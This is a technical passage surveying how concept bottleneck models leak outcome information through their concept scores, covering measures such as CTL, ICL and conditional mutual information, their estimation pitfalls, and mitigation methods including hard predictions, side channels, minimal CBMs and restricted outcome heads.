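I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C)

In the one-dimensional example, where H(Y) = 0.811 bits and I(C;Y) = 0.311 bits, this is the 0.5 bits of leakage found earlier.

In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) estimate this quantity with two classifiers. One predicts the outcome from the true concepts, and the other predicts it from the true and predicted concepts together. The researchers estimate each entropy as the average of −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct outcome. The probabilities have to be well calibrated, so the researchers first rescale each classifier's confidence.

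Tests of the measure used synthetic data with controlled leakage. Each example had 500 or 2,500 features. The first b features determined the concepts, and the rest were used to compute both the outcome and a leakage term added to the concept scores, so raising b should lower the leakage. The tests covered 30 values of b, with results averaged over five runs at each. The estimates mostly fell as b rose, but their reliability depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most stable. Random forests often gave negative estimates, although true mutual information cannot be negative.

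Estimated leakage can be negative because an imperfect classifier overestimates entropy on new data. If the classifier with more inputs overfits, the estimate of H(Y|Ĉ,C) is too high and the leakage estimate is too low. Errors in the other classifier raise the leakage estimate. In a preliminary test on joint models with synthetic data, measured leakage fell as λ rose, as expected. The measure has not yet had a comparable test on real images.

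Makonnen and colleagues also suggest dividing the leakage by I(Y;X|C), the information about the outcome that is in the input but missing from the concepts. The ratio is the share of this information that leaked. In the one-dimensional example, it is 0.5/0.5 = 1.

### Concept-task and inter-concept leakage scores

The two scores of Parisini and colleagues examine concepts one at a time or in pairs. The concept-task leakage score (CTL) for concept i is

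CTL_i = max( 0, ( I(Ĉ_i;Y) − I(C_i;Y) ) / H(Y) )

and the model's CTL is the average over its concepts. In the one-dimensional example, CTL = (0.811 − 0.311)/0.811, or about 0.62. A negative difference means that the model predicted the concept poorly, and the formula sets it to zero.

The inter-concept leakage score (ICL) makes the same comparison between two concepts:

ICL_ij = max( 0, I(Ĉ_i;Ĉ_j)/√(H(Ĉ_i)H(Ĉ_j)) − I(C_i;C_j)/√(H(C_i)H(C_j)) )

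The model's ICL is the average over all pairs. If spurs and joint space narrowing occur independently but the model's predictions for them always agree, ICL for that pair is 1.

CTL and ICL can detect leakage when the concept set is complete, but surplus accuracy and I(Y;Ĉ|C) cannot. For example, suppose each of three findings is independently present in half of all knees, and arthritis is severe when at least two are present. The model predicts two of the findings exactly. When the third finding is present, the model scores it 0.9 in severe knees and 0.8 in the rest. When it is absent, the scores are 0.2 in severe knees and 0.1 in the rest.

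| Measure | One-dimensional example | Three findings |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus accuracy | 25 points | 0 points |
| I(Y;Ĉ\|C) | 0.5 bits | 0 bits |
| CTL | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| ICL | needs two concepts | 0.15 |

The true findings already determine severity, so the predictions add no information about it. But an outcome head could predict severity from the third score alone, and setting that score to 1 could then change a mild grade to severe. The 3dshapes model that lost 67 points had the same problem. Averaging CTL across findings can understate the problem, since CTL is 0.81 for the third finding and zero for the other two. CTL for individual concepts is therefore more useful for deciding which concepts are safe to correct.

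CTL has a blind spot of its own. Suppose the score called "spur" actually tracks joint space narrowing in the same knees. Narrowing and spurs are equally informative about severity, so CTL is zero even though the score is about the wrong finding. ICL would be 1 for that pair if the model also predicts narrowing correctly. If narrowing is not in the concept set, neither score reveals the error, but I(Y;Ĉ|C) for the spur alone would be 0.31 bits. The chain rule for mutual information gives the exact relation:

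I(Y;Ĉ|C) = I(Ĉ;Y) − I(C;Y) + I(Y;C|Ĉ)

The last term is the information that the true concept still adds about the outcome once the predicted concept is known. It is zero if the prediction determines the true concept. Otherwise, the difference that CTL uses can understate leakage, because the information the prediction has lost about the outcome offsets the information it has gained.

### How well the scores predict behaviour

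To test the scores, Parisini and colleagues trained joint models with probabilities and with logits at six or seven values of λ. They made two versions of each task, one with weakly related concepts and one with strongly related ones, and trained 60 or 70 models on each. They correlated each leakage score with the shortfall after replacing all concepts with their true values. They compared the leakage scores with the oracle impurity score, which is computed by training small networks to predict each true concept from the model's predictions for the others.

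| Task | Relation between concepts | CTL | ICL | Oracle impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | weak | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| TabularToy | strong | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites | weak | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites | strong | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes | weak | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes | strong | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

CTL predicts the shortfall better than oracle impurity on all six versions, but ICL does so on only three. The paper calls the CTL correlations significant throughout, although the p-value for TabularToy with strongly related concepts is 0.059. CTL accounts for 29% to 71% of the variation in the shortfall (the squared correlations), so it is informative but does not replace testing interventions directly. The shortfall is also an imperfect standard because, as Parisini and colleagues point out, a small one does not rule out leakage, although a large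 one always indicates it.

Independently trained models with yes-or-no concepts should leak little or nothing, and CTL and ICL also stayed close to zero for them. Oracle impurity was clearly above zero for these models, so its value is hard to interpret on its own.

Parisini and colleagues propose a cautious rule for comparing two models. They count one model as leaking more if its CTL and ICL scores are both higher with high statistical confidence, or if one score is higher and the other is about equal. If one score is higher and the other is lower, the comparison is inconclusive.

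### Four causes, and concept embedding models

Parisini and colleagues use these scores to identify four causes of leakage. Three were discussed earlier: a low concept weight λ, an incomplete concept set and an outcome head too simple for the task. The fourth is a concept representation that can hold more information than the concept labels do. Models that passed logits had a higher minimum leakage on every dataset than models that passed probabilities, and raising λ reduced their leakage less. At low λ, the two types of model leaked about equally.

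Very high values of λ did not help either. On TabularToy, only three of five training runs exceeded 90% outcome accuracy at λ = 10 or more, and on 3dshapes, leakage rose again well above its minimum. Developers can use CTL and ICL to find the range of λ between these extremes.

The fourth cause is stronger in concept embedding models, because they give the outcome head a vector for each concept instead of a single number. Parisini and colleagues used vectors of 16 numbers. Vectors that represented only yes-or-no concepts should have formed two groups for each concept, but these also separated by outcome at every setting tested. Models whose vectors contained more information about the outcome had higher outcome accuracy, but concept accuracy showed no such relation. Raising λ made each vector more informative about both its own concept and the others, even though the researchers had chosen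 data in which the true concepts were almost independent.

CTL and ICL computed on these models' displayed concept probabilities fell as λ rose, much as they do in an ordinary CBM. But the vectors that the outcome head used still contained leakage, so a developer who measured only the displayed probabilities would wrongly conclude that it was disappearing. A leakage score is therefore informative only if it covers everything the outcome head receives.

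### A benchmark and its warning case

A newer benchmark shows that a low score can be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generate pictures of fictional robots of two types. The concepts are visible body parts, such as antennae or the shape of the feet, and a known rule determines the probability of each type. In one version, only six of the ten possible foot shapes appear in the training pictures, and the concept set names only those six. The table gives CTL and ICL for models trained on this incomplete set.

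| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic CBM, which represents each concept as a distribution | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model has a low leakage score because, until someone intervenes, it predicts the robot's type from the image rather than from its concepts. The concept scores therefore don't need to carry extra information about the outcome. The leakage scores come from a single training run, so small differences between the models mean little, but this reason for the energy-based model's low score doesn't depend on the run.

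Skirzyński and colleagues trained the ordinary CBM's concept head on concept labels and its outcome head on true concept values, so no outcome gradient reached the concept scores. The model's CTL of 0.052 describes information in the concept scores, whether or not the outcome head uses it.

The test for use of leaked information replaces the model's concept predictions, on robots selected for intervention, with the same predictions rounded to yes or no. Rounding doesn't change any concept's yes-or-no value, so any loss of accuracy must come from the way the model passes concepts on. The ordinary CBM lost no accuracy, while the concept embedding and probabilistic models each lost about 18 points. The energy-based model lost 6 points as it switched from using the image to using its concepts.

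The same test showed heavy reliance on leakage in a CBM trained on concepts written by a language model. The CBM lost 7.8 points whether it received its own rounded answers or the true ones. Some of that loss may instead arise because this model represents "yes" and "no" by the 5th and 95th percentiles of its scores, and its outcome head rarely receives several such extreme values at once.

### Problems of estimation

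Leakage can be calculated exactly in the one-dimensional example, but in real models it has to be estimated from a finite sample. Parisini and colleagues use a nearest-neighbour estimator, which infers how densely the data lie from each point's distance to its three closest neighbours. It works reasonably well for single scores, but in many dimensions neighbours are far apart and the estimates become biased by an amount that depends on the number of dimensions. Subtracting the information in a yes-or-no label from the information in a 16-number vector would give a result that mixes leakage with this bias. For concept embedding models, Parisini and colleagues therefore compared vectors only with other vectors of the same length. Those comparisons show which model's vectors contain more information about the outcome, but not how much of it exceeds what the true concepts contain.

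Numerical precision also affects single scores. Converting a logit to a probability is reversible, so in exact arithmetic it does not change mutual information. But neural networks often use single-precision arithmetic, which rounds the steeper score considered earlier, σ(20x), to exactly 1 for every x above about 0.87. This rounding lowers CTL from 0.62 to 0.43, while the logits of the same concept head still give 0.62. A developer should compute leakage on the numbers that the outcome head receives, in the same format.

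Another estimator smooths the data before comparing densities. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) replaces each point with a small bell curve and adds the curves up. This makes CTL differentiable, so training can reduce it directly. The width of the curves follows a standard rule, 1.06 × standard deviation × N^(−1/5) for N points. With 1,000 points from the original one-dimensional example, the width is about 0.11. All inputs with a positive outcome have scores between 0.953 and 0.998, a range less than half that width. Smoothing would therefore blur much of the difference that makes the outcome predictable.

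ICL has another difficulty because it divides by the entropy of the scores. For a continuous score, the standard entropy formula depends on the score's scale, and its result is never positive when the score is a probability. The value of ICL therefore depends partly on how the software handles this, so comparisons should use the same code and settings.

### Noisy labels that look like leakage

All these measures treat the concept labels as correct, so random labelling errors can look like leakage. Suppose that in the invented set of 100 knees, annotators mislabel spurs at random on one knee in five, regardless of severity.

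| | Accuracy in predicting severity | Information about severity |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy spur labels | 68% | 0.10 bits |
| True spurs | 80% | 0.28 bits |

With enough images, a network can average out random labelling mistakes and learn to recognise real spurs. Its predictions would contain information only about spurs, yet they would have a surplus accuracy of 12 points, a CTL of 0.18 and conditional information of 0.18 bits. By these measures, a concept head with no leakage would look worse than any of the robot models. Labels biased by the outcome cause the opposite error, hiding leakage that is present.

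Label noise might also explain part of a result from Moreau and colleagues. In a joint model that sorts news articles using text and pictures, they found more concept-task leakage in the concepts that the model predicted worst. They interpret this as a link between poor concept detection and leakage. But software generated the concept labels from similarity scores, and noisy labels would produce the same pattern. The model's predictions would match such labels poorly while containing more information about the topic than the labels do.

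Better labels on a test sample can help to distinguish real leakage from random mistakes. If several radiologists read the same x-rays independently and a developer recomputes the scores against their consensus, the part of CTL caused by random mistakes should shrink, while the part caused by real leakage should remain.

### Separating the training signal from the soft scores

Leaked information can enter the concept scores through the outcome loss or be left there by concept training, and a single leakage score does not distinguish between the two. A developer can test this by training two concept heads with the same architecture, starting weights, images and concept labels. One is trained only on the concept loss, as in staged training, and the other is trained jointly on the concept and outcome losses. The developer then freezes both heads, fits a new outcome head of the same form to each,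 and compares the results on the same test data.

The comparison also reduces the problem of noisy labels. If CTL for a concept is above zero in both heads, the term for the true concept cancels:

CTL_joint − CTL_staged = ( I(Ĉ_joint;Y) − I(Ĉ_staged;Y) ) / H(Y)

Parisini and colleagues did not make this comparison. Their joint models used soft scores and their independent models used rounded ones, so both the training signal and the form of the scores differed. Saralajew and colleagues came closer with their bird experiment, which compared heads of the same architecture trained with and without species labels. But concept accuracy fell sharply in the jointly trained version, so its 12-point advantage in species accuracy is the net effect of gaining species information and losing concept information.

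Rounding the scores is a useful second test but cannot replace the first, as the earlier version of the one-dimensional example with a second input v shows. The table gives the best accuracy an outcome head could reach for two possible outcomes, again assuming that joint training encodes the outcome in small differences between scores and leaves every rounded concept correct.

| Scores | Outcome "x is above 1" | Outcome "v is above 0" |
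|---|---|---|
| Staged, soft | 100% | 50% |
| Staged, rounded | 75% | 50% |
| Joint, soft | 100% | 100% |
| Joint, rounded | 75% | 50% |

Rounding the scores from the jointly trained head lowers accuracy for both outcomes, so rounding alone can't identify where the leaked information came from. Comparison with the staged head shows that the information about x was present without any outcome gradient, while the information about v came from joint training.

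Leakage from frozen heads varied widely between runs on the four-cloud data, so the comparison needs several random starts to show whether the difference exceeds that variation. Training joint heads at several values of λ gives further evidence, because leakage caused by the outcome loss should shrink towards the staged level as λ rises, as long as training still succeeds. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage stayed above zero even at high λ, which is consistent with soft scores still leaking information when the outcome gradient is weak. If the trunk had already learned the outcome, however, both heads would receive that information and the comparison would not reveal it.

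Joint scores might also predict the outcome better simply because joint training makes them more detailed. A control outcome that neither head used in training can rule this out. For the knee model, the control could be whether the x-ray shows a left or a right knee, which should have little to do with severity. If the joint scores predict severity better than the staged scores do, but predict left or right no better, the extra information probably comes from the outcome labels.

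## Methods that restrict what the concept head passes on

A frozen concept head can still leak. Developers can also limit leakage by passing on less of each score, penalising excess information during training, or restricting which concepts each outcome may depend on. Some of these methods are used alongside freezing, while others keep joint training and try to reduce the leakage it causes.

### Hard predictions

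A hard CBM passes only yes-or-no concept values to the outcome head, so the outcome head cannot use an input's distance from the decision boundary.

Rounding also discards uncertainty about whether a concept is present. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep some of it by sampling. They train the outcome head f on true concept values. At test time they draw 200 sets of yes-or-no concepts from the predicted probabilities, run f on each set and average the results. The table shows both versions applied to the invented set of 100 knees, in which 80% of knees with a spur and 20% of those without one have severe arthritis. The last three columns give the model's predicted chance of severe arthritis.

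| Group | Spur score | f fitted to soft scores | f given rounded scores | f averaged over samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spur, severe (40) | 0.95 | 100% | 80% | 77% |
| Spur, mild (10) | 0.85 | 0% | 80% | 71% |
| No spur, severe (10) | 0.15 | 100% | 20% | 29% |
| No spur, mild (40) | 0.05 | 0% | 20% | 23% |

With rounding or sampling, the model grades 80 knees correctly, the same number as with true concepts. With sampling, the spur probability affects the result, but f receives only ones and zeros, so it cannot use the difference between 0.95 and 0.85.

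Hard concept predictions can still leak information about the outcome through their errors. Suppose a model has 20 concepts for rare findings, none of which is present in any knee, and the outcome has four equally common grades. A concept head could mark no findings for the lowest grade and one particular finding for each of the others. The outcome head could then predict the grade perfectly from concepts that are 96% accurate. Joint training would favor this code if the developer let gradients pass through the rounding step. Training the concept head first and then freezing it removes that pressure, but an outcome head fitted to its rounded predictions could still exploit errors that happen to track the grade. Independent training prevents this by fitting the outcome head to the true concept values, so hard predictions work best when added to a frozen concept head and an independently trained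 outcome head. Even then, many hard concepts can predict an outcome without being relevant to it, as the experiment with random concepts showed.

How much accuracy a model loses with hard concepts depends on how much the soft model was leaking. Kalampalikis and colleagues tested models on pictures of clothing with eight concepts, such as "tops" and "shoes", whose true values identify the item only 60% of the time. A joint CBM with soft scores reached 91.2% accuracy, while a stochastic CBM with hard concepts reached 57.7%. Most of that gap comes from leakage, because the eight concepts alone can't support accuracy above about 60%.

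### Predicting concepts one after another

Even when the concept set is complete, a hard CBM can lose accuracy because it predicts each concept separately. Suppose an image leaves it unclear whether an animal has fur or scales, and each has a probability of 0.5. Separate draws give the animal both features a quarter of the time and neither another quarter of the time. Neither combination appears in the outcome head's training data. Unlike a hard outcome head, a soft one can learn what two scores of 0.5 mean together.

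Havasi and colleagues address this with an autoregressive concept head, which predicts concepts in a fixed order and uses the earlier answers as inputs for the later ones:

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x, c₁) · … · p(c_k | x, c₁, …, c_{k−1})

During training, each factor receives the true values of the earlier concepts. At test time, the model draws a value for the first concept, uses it to predict the second, and continues down the list. Once it has drawn "fur", the probability of "scales" falls to zero. If a user corrects a concept late in the list, the model gives more weight to the draws that made the corrected value likely, so the correction also affects earlier concepts.

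The researchers tested the design on the bird data and on hospital records from 17,289 patients. The hospital outcome is an early warning score from 0 to 15. The 22 hospital concepts are conditions such as "severe fever", which the researchers defined by rule because the records had no concept labels. Both concept sets are complete. "All concepts" in the table is the share of examples for which the model gets every concept right, a much stricter measure than the concept accuracies reported so far.

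| Model | Hospital, all concepts | Hospital, outcome | Birds, all concepts | Birds, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, staged | 38.7% | 47.6% | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

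The autoregressive model comes within a point of the best joint model on the bird data and slightly exceeds it on the hospital data. The joint bird model with λ = 0.01 is a clear case of leakage, since it predicts 82% of species correctly but almost never gets all the concepts right.

Other differences in the bird columns are harder to interpret. Havasi and colleagues attribute the soft models' low concept accuracy to leakage, but the soft independent model receives no outcome gradient and shares its concept objective with the ordinary hard model. They trained the soft models for 60 passes through the data and the hard one for 150, which probably explains much of the gap in concept accuracy (48.1% against 68.0%). On the hospital data, the soft independent and hard models both trained for 20 passes and have identical concept accuracy. The hard bird models also had a larger outcome head.

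The bird labels also favour the autoregressive design. They are assigned by species, so at most 200 combinations of concepts occur, and learning which concepts go together is close to learning the species. That may be why the model's accuracy on complete concept sets (81.4%) almost equals its species accuracy (81.7%). The gain could be smaller if each image were labelled individually.

The autoregressive head recovers accuracy that hard predictions lose, but it does not itself block any leakage. It is compatible with freezing because both heads learn separately from true labels. It trains more slowly than a soft model, taking about seven times as long for each pass through the hospital data and about five times as long for complete training on the bird data.

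### Side channels for missing information

If the concepts are incomplete, a better concept head cannot supply what they leave out. Havasi and colleagues therefore add a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no units, u, which learns from the outcome labels. The training objective to maximise, averaged over the examples, is

log p(c | x) + log E_{u ∼ p(u|x)} [ p(y | c, u) ]

For each example, the network predicts both the named concepts and the unnamed units. The developer draws values for the unnamed units and gives them to the outcome head f, together with the true values of the named concepts. A yes-or-no draw has no gradient, so the developer uses the REINFORCE estimator, which makes a draw more probable in proportion to how well f predicts the outcome with it.

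Since f receives true concept values in training, the outcome loss does not directly distort the named predictions. But the named and unnamed outputs share layers that outcome gradients can still change, so the training is partly joint. A developer who wants the full protection of freezing can train and freeze the concept head first, then train the side channel as a separate network.

With part of the concept set withheld, the side channel brought the hard model up to the accuracy of a soft joint model. It had 20 units for the hospital data and 100 for the birds. Havasi and colleagues also trained a small network to guess the unnamed units from the named concepts alone. Its guesses can replace the side channel at test time, and accuracy then drops back to that of a hard model without one. The comparison gives a completeness score:

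completeness = I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X)

This score is the share of the available information about the outcome that the named concepts contain. In the one-dimensional example, it is 0.311/0.811, or 0.38. A low score is a reason for a developer to look for missing concepts instead of relying on the side channel.

The drawback of a side channel is that the named concepts explain only part of the prediction. Ragkousis and Parbhoo add that the channel's contents are hard to interpret and may overlap with the named concepts. If the channel also encodes "bone spur", correcting the named concept may barely change the predicted grade.

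A decorrelation penalty discourages such copies by adding the squared correlation between each side-channel output and each concept score to the training loss. This removes simple duplicates but does not guarantee independence. Suppose a side-channel unit is 0 for knees without a spur and either 1 or −1, equally often, for knees with one. Its average is 0 in both groups, so it has zero correlation with spurs, yet it identifies every spur. The penalty can also remove useful information. If cysts tend to occur alongside spurs, a unit that detects cysts would correlate with the spur score and be penalized, even though cysts are a different finding. Decorrelation works with either training order, but it can change only the side channel when the concept head is frozen, while in joint training it can also change the concept scores.

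Kalampalikis and colleagues limit the side channel by switching it off at random during training, so the outcome head has to learn to predict from concepts alone. They measure the concepts' share of the model's predictive power with a method based on Shapley values, which divide credit among inputs. Switching the side channel off more often raised this share. On the clothing data, the side channel raised their model's outcome accuracy from 57.1% to 92.4% while concept accuracy stayed at 99.1%.

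Even with a side channel, joint training can still leak outcome information into the named scores. Moreau and colleagues tested CT-CBM, a jointly trained model that uses its side channel only during training, on news articles with pictures. Its concept-task leakage score (CTL) was 0.377, compared with 0.027 for an independently trained model.

### Minimal concept bottleneck models

Hard predictions change what the outcome head receives but not the underlying scores. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes the minimal CBM, which tries to remove excess information from the scores themselves. It uses a variational penalty, which replaces a quantity that can't be computed with an upper bound that training can reduce.

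Let z be the score for "bone spur" on x-ray x, and c its label.

1. The penalty targets I(Z;X|C), the information about the x-ray that remains in the score once the label is known. It is zero if the score depends on the x-ray only through whether there is a spur.
2. This quantity equals the average of log [ p(z|x) / p(z|c) ]. The difficulty is p(z|c), the spread of scores over all knees with the same label, which has no simple formula.
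3. The developer replaces it with a chosen distribution q(z|c), a bell curve centred on 3 for knees with a spur and on −3 for the others. The KL divergence, written D below, measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. Therefore

I(Z;X|C) = E[ D(p(z|x) ‖ q(z|c)) ] − E[ D(p(z|c) ‖ q(z|c)) ] ≤ E[ D(p(z|x) ‖ q(z|c)) ]

4. The score also becomes a bell curve. The network outputs a centre m(x), and training adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. For two bell curves of equal width, the divergence is half the squared distance between their centres.

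The penalty thus reduces to a squared error. With t = 3 or −3 as the target for each concept, the training loss is

L_Y + λ L_C + γ Σ ( m(x) − t )²

where the sum runs over the concepts and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

The ordinary concept loss allows leakage because it barely distinguishes between confident scores. For a knee without a spur, logits of −4 and −6 give losses of 0.018 and 0.002, so a network can use the difference between them to encode severity with almost no increase in loss. Their squared distances from −3 are 1 and 9, so the new term penalises that difference much more heavily. The noise also hides small gaps. If severe and mild knees without spurs had centres at −2.5 and −3.5, an outcome head could separate them perfectly without noise, but with noise the best threshold is right about 69% of the time, and the bound limits the excess information to 0.18 bits.

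The paper trains these models jointly. Two of its tests use MPI3D and Shapes3D, image collections with controlled factors. The outcome is an object's shape, which depends partly on a factor that the concepts omit, such as the object's horizontal position or the colour of the floor. "Hidden" in the table is the share of uncertainty about the omitted factors that the scores remove for someone who already knows the true concepts. For the birds, the omitted factors are groups of attributes.

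| Model | MPI3D, hidden | MPI3D, outcome | Shapes3D, hidden | Shapes3D, outcome | Birds, hidden | Birds, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.1% | 100% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Hard autoregressive CBM | 28.2% | 24.2% | 18.4% | 29.7% | 3.9% | 75.5% |
| Minimal CBM, low γ | 10.7% | 92.7% | 2.5% | 100% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal CBM, medium γ | 6.7% | 46.0% | 0.2% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
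| Minimal CBM, high γ | 0.0% | 24.9% | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The hard model's scores contain as much hidden information as the joint CBM's. Its outcome head cannot use these scores, but a user who reads the unrounded probabilities, or a developer who fits a new head to them, could still pick up the hidden information. At high γ, the minimal CBM removes this information from the scores on the two controlled datasets, and its outcome accuracy falls to about that of the hard model.

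A weak penalty can give false reassurance. On Shapes3D with low γ, the hidden share is only 2.5%, yet the model predicts the outcome perfectly, although the hard model's result suggests that the concepts support only about 30% accuracy. The scores no longer reveal the floor and wall colours, but they must still contain the missing information about the outcome, which those colours help to determine. Developers should therefore test for omitted factors and also compare outcome accuracy with the accuracy that the true concepts allow.

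In practice the omitted factors have no labels, so γ has to be tuned with a proxy for hidden information. Centred kernel alignment, which measures how closely similarities between scores match similarities between concept labels, tracked hidden information fairly well on all five datasets. The penalty works less well on varied photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images of ten kinds of object, even high γ reduced the hidden share only from 18.5% to 17.6%.

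The penalty could also supplement freezing. It uses only images and concept labels, so a developer could include it in the concept-only stage, where no outcome loss opposes it. The paper did not test this combination, but it found that the joint CBM's scores also contained information about factors unrelated to the outcome, 7.4% on MPI3D and 20.6% on Shapes3D. The minimal CBM reduced both to zero at every γ, which suggests that even a weak penalty is enough when the outcome loss does not reward keeping the information.

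### Penalties on total information

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise a broader quantity, I(X;Ĉ), which is all the information about the image that the concept predictions contain. In simplified form, the loss is

L_Y + L_C + β I(X;Ĉ)

One variant estimates I(X;Ĉ) directly, and the other replaces it with a term based on the entropy of the concept predictions. Unlike the minimal CBM's penalty, this penalty also applies to the information a spur score needs to detect spurs, so the concept loss has to preserve that information.

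Galliamov and colleagues applied the penalty to several existing models. The table shows results on the bird data for the direct-estimate variant. Impurity is the oracle impurity score, which measures leakage between concepts.

| Model | Species accuracy, without → with | Impurity, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint | 70.8% → 72.6% | 4.69 → 2.00 |
| Hard, joint | 65.0% → 65.5% | 4.31 → 2.56 |
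| Hard, independent | 64.4% → 69.1% | 3.77 → 3.69 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 76.1% → 77.4% | 3.90 → 2.72 |

The penalty roughly halves impurity in the soft joint model. In the independently trained model, it changes impurity by much less than the variation between runs. The evidence therefore supports using the penalty to correct joint training more than combining it with freezing the concept head.

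It is unclear why the method works. Species accuracy rises in every row, whereas removing leakage should usually lower it or leave it unchanged. When Galliamov and colleagues measured information during training, some ordinary CBMs retained less information about the image than the penalised versions did, so the penalty does not always achieve its purpose of restricting total information. They suggest that ordinary CBMs compress indiscriminately and lose useful features, while the penalty removes mainly noise. The penalised models' predictions also contained more information about the outcome. Some of that may come from better concept detection, but it could equally be concept-task leakage, which oracle impurity does not measure.

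### Penalising the leakage score directly

Moreau and colleagues put a leakage score into the training loss of their joint model, f-CBM. For each concept, the added term is

[ ( I(Ĉ;Y) − I(C;Y) ) / H(Y) ]²

This term is CTL, except that it squares values instead of setting negative ones to zero. The method increases the term's weight gradually from zero so that the network can learn the concepts first. It also replaces the linear outcome head, whose simplicity can itself cause leakage, with a layer that applies a learned curve to each concept score and adds the results.

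On the news data, the leakage term reduced average CTL from 0.279 to 0.075, while outcome accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 98.0%. The flexible head alone reduced CTL from 0.208 to 0.145 and halved the concept error. Compared with independent training, the full f-CBM had lower CTL (0.005 against 0.027) and slightly higher accuracy (97.7% against 97.3%). On a reduced bird task with 15 species and the larger of two pretrained trunks, f-CBM was much more accurate than independent training (85.3% against 72.3%), but had higher CTL (0.045 against 0.025) and more than three times the concept error.

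Training on a leakage score makes that score less trustworthy as a test. CTL is computed for each concept alone, so it misses information that a pair of scores carries together. Suppose half of all knees are severe. A network could shift the spur score up on bright x-rays and down on dark ones, then shift the narrowing score in the same direction as the spur score for severe knees and in the opposite direction for mild ones. If brightness is unrelated to severity, neither shift alone reveals anything about severity, and the two shifts are independent of each other. CTL and the inter-concept score would not detect this leakage, but an outcome head could recover severity perfectly by comparing the two scores. A developer should therefore check such a model with a measure that was not used in training, such as I(Y;Ĉ|C) computed over all the concepts jointly.

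Squaring the term creates another risk, because when a concept prediction contains too little information about the outcome, the network can lower the loss by adding more from any source. If a concept head got one spur in five wrong, like the annotators in the earlier noisy-label example, it could lower the loss by adding 0.18 bits of information about severity that have nothing to do with spurs.

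This penalty fits poorly with strict staged training because it requires outcome labels, and including it in the first stage would let them influence the concept head again. Moreau and colleagues nevertheless added their leakage term and flexible head to an independent model. Measured leakage fell by 74% on the news data and 46% on a text dataset, while accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points. The minimal CBM's penalty is a better match for a developer who wants the concept head to learn from concept labels alone.

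### Trees that show where leakage enters

Ragkousis and Parbhoo allow some leakage but confine it to places where it can be seen. Their outcome head is a decision tree. The staged version works as follows.

1. Fit a tree to the true yes-or-no concepts, with a minimum number of examples in each leaf, or end point. No leakage is possible at this stage.
2. For each leaf, collect the training examples that end there. Replace the concepts on the path to that leaf with the frozen head's probabilities, and leave all other concepts as yes or no.
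3. Try to extend the leaf with a smaller tree, using the same minimum leaf size. If no useful split exists, leave it alone.

All examples in a leaf have the same yes-or-no values for the concepts on its path, so a new split on one of those concepts must use differences in its soft score. The fall in outcome entropy after the split measures the leakage in bits. In the set of 100 knees, the "spur" leaf holds 40 severe and 10 mild knees, with an entropy of 0.72 bits. Splitting the leaf at a spur probability of 0.9 separates them perfectly, so the measured leakage is 0.72 bits. With a minimum leaf size of 15, the tree could not make this split, and the leakage would be neither measured nor used for prediction.

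In one of their bird examples, the available concepts could not distinguish red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The extended tree separated them by whether the probability of "solid breast pattern" was below 70%. A user can see that this prediction depends on a soft score and choose to stop at the hard tree, which only narrows the bird down to the two species.

The same procedure can inspect a jointly trained concept head. On a small digit task with 15 paths, the staged version extended three, and no split leaked more than 0.23 bits. The joint version extended six, and five of those had a split that leaked more than 0.7 bits. This agrees with the results of the one-concept knee models.

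Confining leakage removes most of the accuracy gained from it. With 45 of the 112 bird concepts, the hard tree identified 46.5% of birds correctly, the confined version 47.4% and a fully soft staged tree 55.6%. In its staged form, the method supplements freezing the concept head. Applied to a joint model, it reveals and confines the use of leaked information but does not correct the concept scores. Large trees are also hard to inspect as a whole, so a user may have to examine one path at a time.

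### Fixed links between concepts and outcomes

A fully connected outcome head can use any concept score to predict any outcome. CREAM, developed by Kalampalikis and colleagues, keeps only the connections permitted by a graph that an expert draws and sets the rest to zero. On the clothing data, "T-shirt", "pullover" and "shirt" may depend on the concept "tops" but not on "shoes", so information about shirts that leaks into the shoe score does not affect those three predictions. The graph can also link concepts to one another or mark some as mutually exclusive.

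Kalampalikis and colleagues trained versions without the side channel to find out which restriction matters. Surplus is the accuracy above the 60% achievable with true concepts.

| Restriction | Outcome accuracy | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Links among concepts only | 90.3% | 30.3 points |
| The same, with mutually exclusive concepts | 67.6% | 7.6 points |
| Links from concepts to outcomes only | 57.3% | 0 points |

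Restricting the links from concepts to outcomes removed the entire surplus, even though the model used soft scores and joint training. But restricted links do not, in principle, stop a score from carrying extra information. An outcome head could divide the "tops" score into three bands, one for each kind of garment, just as the one-concept knee models encoded the grade in a single score. Joint training did not produce that solution here, but it might when a score can vary more.

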